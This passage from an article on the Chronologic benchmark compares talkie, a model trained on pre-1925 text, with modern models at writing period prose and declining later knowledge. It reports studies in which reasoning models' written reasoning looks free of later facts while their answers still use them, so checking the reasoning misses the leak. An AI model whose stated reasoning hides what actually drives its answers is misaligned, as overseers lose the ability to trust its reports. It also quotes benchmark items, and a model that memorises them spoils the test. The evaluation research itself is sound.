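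Fine-tuning removes much of this disadvantage. After the team fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 119 books from 1875 to 1924, its accuracy on missing text rose from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to talkie's. The model improved much less on new passages, where an answer has to suit a particular writer as well as a period.

Talkie's chat version, which its makers tuned on old reference books and then with Claude's help, scores about the same as the base version on the first two kinds of question. On knowledge and inference, its score falls from 44.0% to 25.1%, or about 44 fewer correct answers out of 234. The drop is far too large to be chance, but the model didn't necessarily lose knowledge. The right answer to 62 of these questions is "insufficient information". If tuning made talkie less likely to give that reply, those questions alone could account for the whole drop. Tuning may also have made short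 answers less probable than full sentences.

In History-Event, where models write their answers, the chat version of talkie did far better than the base version. Researchers who want to ask talkie questions therefore need the chat version, while the base version is better for reading probabilities.

### Scoring free answers

When the models write their own answers to the questions in *Chronologic*, the modern ones do much better. Each column in the table is scored out of 100, and the last shows how well the style of the answers fits the requested date.

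| Model | Missing text | New passages | Knowledge and inference | Fit to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 |
| Talkie, chat | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
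| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

Talkie's poor results have a lot to do with its difficulty following instructions. Its base version often assigns a higher probability to the authentic missing text than to the alternatives, but hardly ever writes an acceptable version itself. The team suspects that even the chat version struggles with the format of these questions. The free-answer results don't include talkie's modern twin, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from old training text and how much from talkie's size and limited tuning.

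More surprisingly, GPT-6 Astra also fits the requested date better than talkie. The team measured this with a model trained to date passages by their wording. For instance, an 1888 medical textbook gives the "real cause" of blood flow, where a modern model wrote "primary driver", a phrase rare before 1960. Talkie's training text spans many decades, and nothing in it forces the model to keep them apart. Its base version sounds about 30 years too late on average, and its chat version about 13. The tuning may have helped because the chat version follows the stated date better, or because the etiquette manuals pulled it back towards the Victorian period, as the essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* suggests.

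Even the best models still exaggerate the period style. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and their women can be excessively pious. A second automated judge, which looks for signs of machine writing, gave GPT-6 Astra only 23.7 out of 100 and the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 88.4. The team advises against relying heavily on this measure because fine-tuning easily improves the score.

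The team also gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions of their context. Its score on new passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so the model does use the descriptions. But it kept about four fifths of its score while writing for the wrong person, place or date. Much of the score must therefore come from general competence and a broadly old-fashioned manner.

### Declining to use later knowledge

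One of the 62 questions about unavailable knowledge asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, from the perspective of a 1924 radio handbook. Ferrite antennas did not exist until the 1940s, so the correct answer is "insufficient information", which the instructions offer as an option. The wrong answers include the antenna's real advantages, such as its compact size.

*Chronologic* includes these 62 questions in the knowledge score and gives no separate result for them. GPT-6 Astra, one of the best models, missed 3.9% of the available points, equivalent to about nine questions. Even if all of those were among the 62, it would have scored about 85% on them.

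A good result here means different things for the two kinds of model. GPT-6 Astra, a modern model, can recognise the trap by using information it is supposed to lack, namely when ferrite antennas appeared. Talkie, a period model, should not have that information, so it has to recognise that the term is unfamiliar instead of inventing an antenna.

Knowledge of later events can affect a model's answer without appearing in it. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models instructed to respect an earlier cutoff. The models changed their answers as instructed on about 82.5% of questions that asked directly about a later fact, but on only 19.2% of questions about its consequences. For example, a model with a cutoff of 2018 should answer that the next Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 came after the cutoff. Two reasoning models did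 better on the questions about consequences, at about 50% and 71%.

Better reasoning does not always help, however. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 52% gap mentioned at the start, found that reasoning models' written reasoning was free of later facts in 98.8% of cases. Yet these models had a larger advantage than the other models on questions whose outcomes they had been trained on, so a researcher who checked only the written reasoning would have missed the leak.

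Knowledge can also leak into opinions. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told models to play people who had never heard of a certain product or organisation. The models never claimed to know it when asked directly, but they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented items with similar names. Some of this difference could come from how the names sound, since the invented names may not have been perfect matches. If the rest is leaked knowledge, a modern model playing a voter of 1913 could also favour causes that later succeeded, without mentioning that they did.

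Some recent models are better at keeping a character's knowledge separate from their own. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, gave models a scene containing facts that the character could not have heard or understood. Five of six commercial models rarely used those facts, but one of the five leaked noticeably more when the layout of the scene and the description of the character were changed. Ignoring a sentence in a prompt is also a much smaller task than ignoring a century of training text.

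### AI judges of historical fit

All the free-answer scores except the two for style come from Claude models. For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each answer with the authentic one, with neither labelled, and passed the answer if it was at least as good as the authentic one. In trials with answers of known quality, the judge passed 2.7% of the wrong answers and rejected an estimated 4.2% of the right ones. The 2.7% figure makes the judge look slightly better than it was, because the team had already moved the questions on which it did badly to a different scoring method.

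That method covers the other 346 questions, including all those that ask for new passages. Claude Sonnet 5 compares the answer with each authentic and wrong answer in turn, using a list of reasons for rejection written for that question. Chronologic converts the answer's wins and losses into a score, on a scale set so that a typical authentic answer gets 90, although the data alone would have put it between 33 and 65. The scores are therefore better for comparing models with each other than for measuring how far any of them is from genuine prose.

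One question asks what an American army engineer would have written in 1861 about new smooth-bore guns and their rifled rivals. GPT-4o's answer scored only 16 points. It predicted that both types would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", which was probably judged too confident about the future. An imitation by Claude Opus 5, included among the reference answers, scored almost the same as one of the two genuine passages. The team had already marked the imitation as partly acceptable, so this result was not simply a judging error. Still, a Claude judge may favor Claude's prose, so the team tested no Anthropic models. Talkie's chat version could also benefit, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers during training, but its low scores suggest that any benefit was small.

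The team checked the second method against six human readers, who chose the better of two answers in 90 pairs. Two readers of the same pair agreed 66.7% of the time, and readers agreed with the scoring model 68.9% of the time (chance would give 50%). The team deliberately included many close pairs, so these figures understate agreement on ordinary pairs. They estimate that each ten-point difference between two models' scores on new passages makes a reader about five percentage points more likely to prefer the higher-scoring model. By that estimate, readers would choose GPT-5.6 over talkie's chat version about 69% of the time, a smaller lead than their scores of 71.7 and 32.9 suggest.

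Human agreement is a weak standard here because living readers have no experience of the period either. Grigorian and Yaghoobian gave two English scholars ten genuine Victorian passages and ten by TimeCapsuleLLM. The scholars mistook 40% to 50% of the genuine passages for machine writing. One rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought "brick-and-mortar" was a phrase from the 1990s. Two readers and twenty passages are too few to establish an error rate, but the Dickens example shows that an expert can mistake genuine period language for an anachronism.

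AI judges can make systematic mistakes about old texts too. In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026), Creanga and Dinu asked six modern models to rate how warm or cold a month had been, based on historical German weather reports. Compared with experts' ratings, all six overestimated warmth more in later texts. The researchers suspect that the models apply present-day knowledge that the climate has warmed. The effect was small. Removing the dates barely changed it in the four models they retested, but spelling could still have revealed a text's age. *Chronologic* reduces this kind of risk by giving its judge authentic answers for comparison, but a researcher asking a new question about the past would not have such answers.

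### Plausible answers and evidence about the past

A high score for free answers means that a model can write something that might have appeared in a given context, but it doesn't show how common the opinion expressed was. Suppose that 80% of magazine articles on a subject in 1910 took one side and 20% took the other. A model that always wrote a convincing article for the minority could get full marks, as could one that always wrote for the majority, but a historian couldn't learn the balance of opinion from either.

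Likelihood is more useful for that purpose because it covers many possible answers. *Chronologic* describes a possible experiment that would take a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure how its probability changes with the date, country and genre given to the model. A model that estimated these probabilities well could show, for instance, that novels already treated some officially improper behaviour as normal. The result would describe what people printed, and *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* requires further evidence for any claim about what a population thought.

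A commercial model would be a poor substitute in such an experiment even if its maker published the probabilities. Its training text includes a century of later writing about the period, so it may give a later historian's view of 1910 in the style of 1910. A researcher testing that historian's theory could find support for it only because the model had learned the theory from the historian's book. Talkie's training text also contains some later documents, but far fewer, and its makers can try to remove them.

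For a classroom conversation, the modern models are already the better choice, and they are improving quickly. The best OpenAI score on new passages rose from 26.0 (GPT-4o, 2024) to 71.7 (GPT-5.6, 2026). The team thinks the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that review their own answers for anachronisms, because reasoning models can often identify their own weak answers. Given a choice between the authentic answer and one of their own low-scoring attempts, reasoning models picked the authentic one 71% to 84% of the time.
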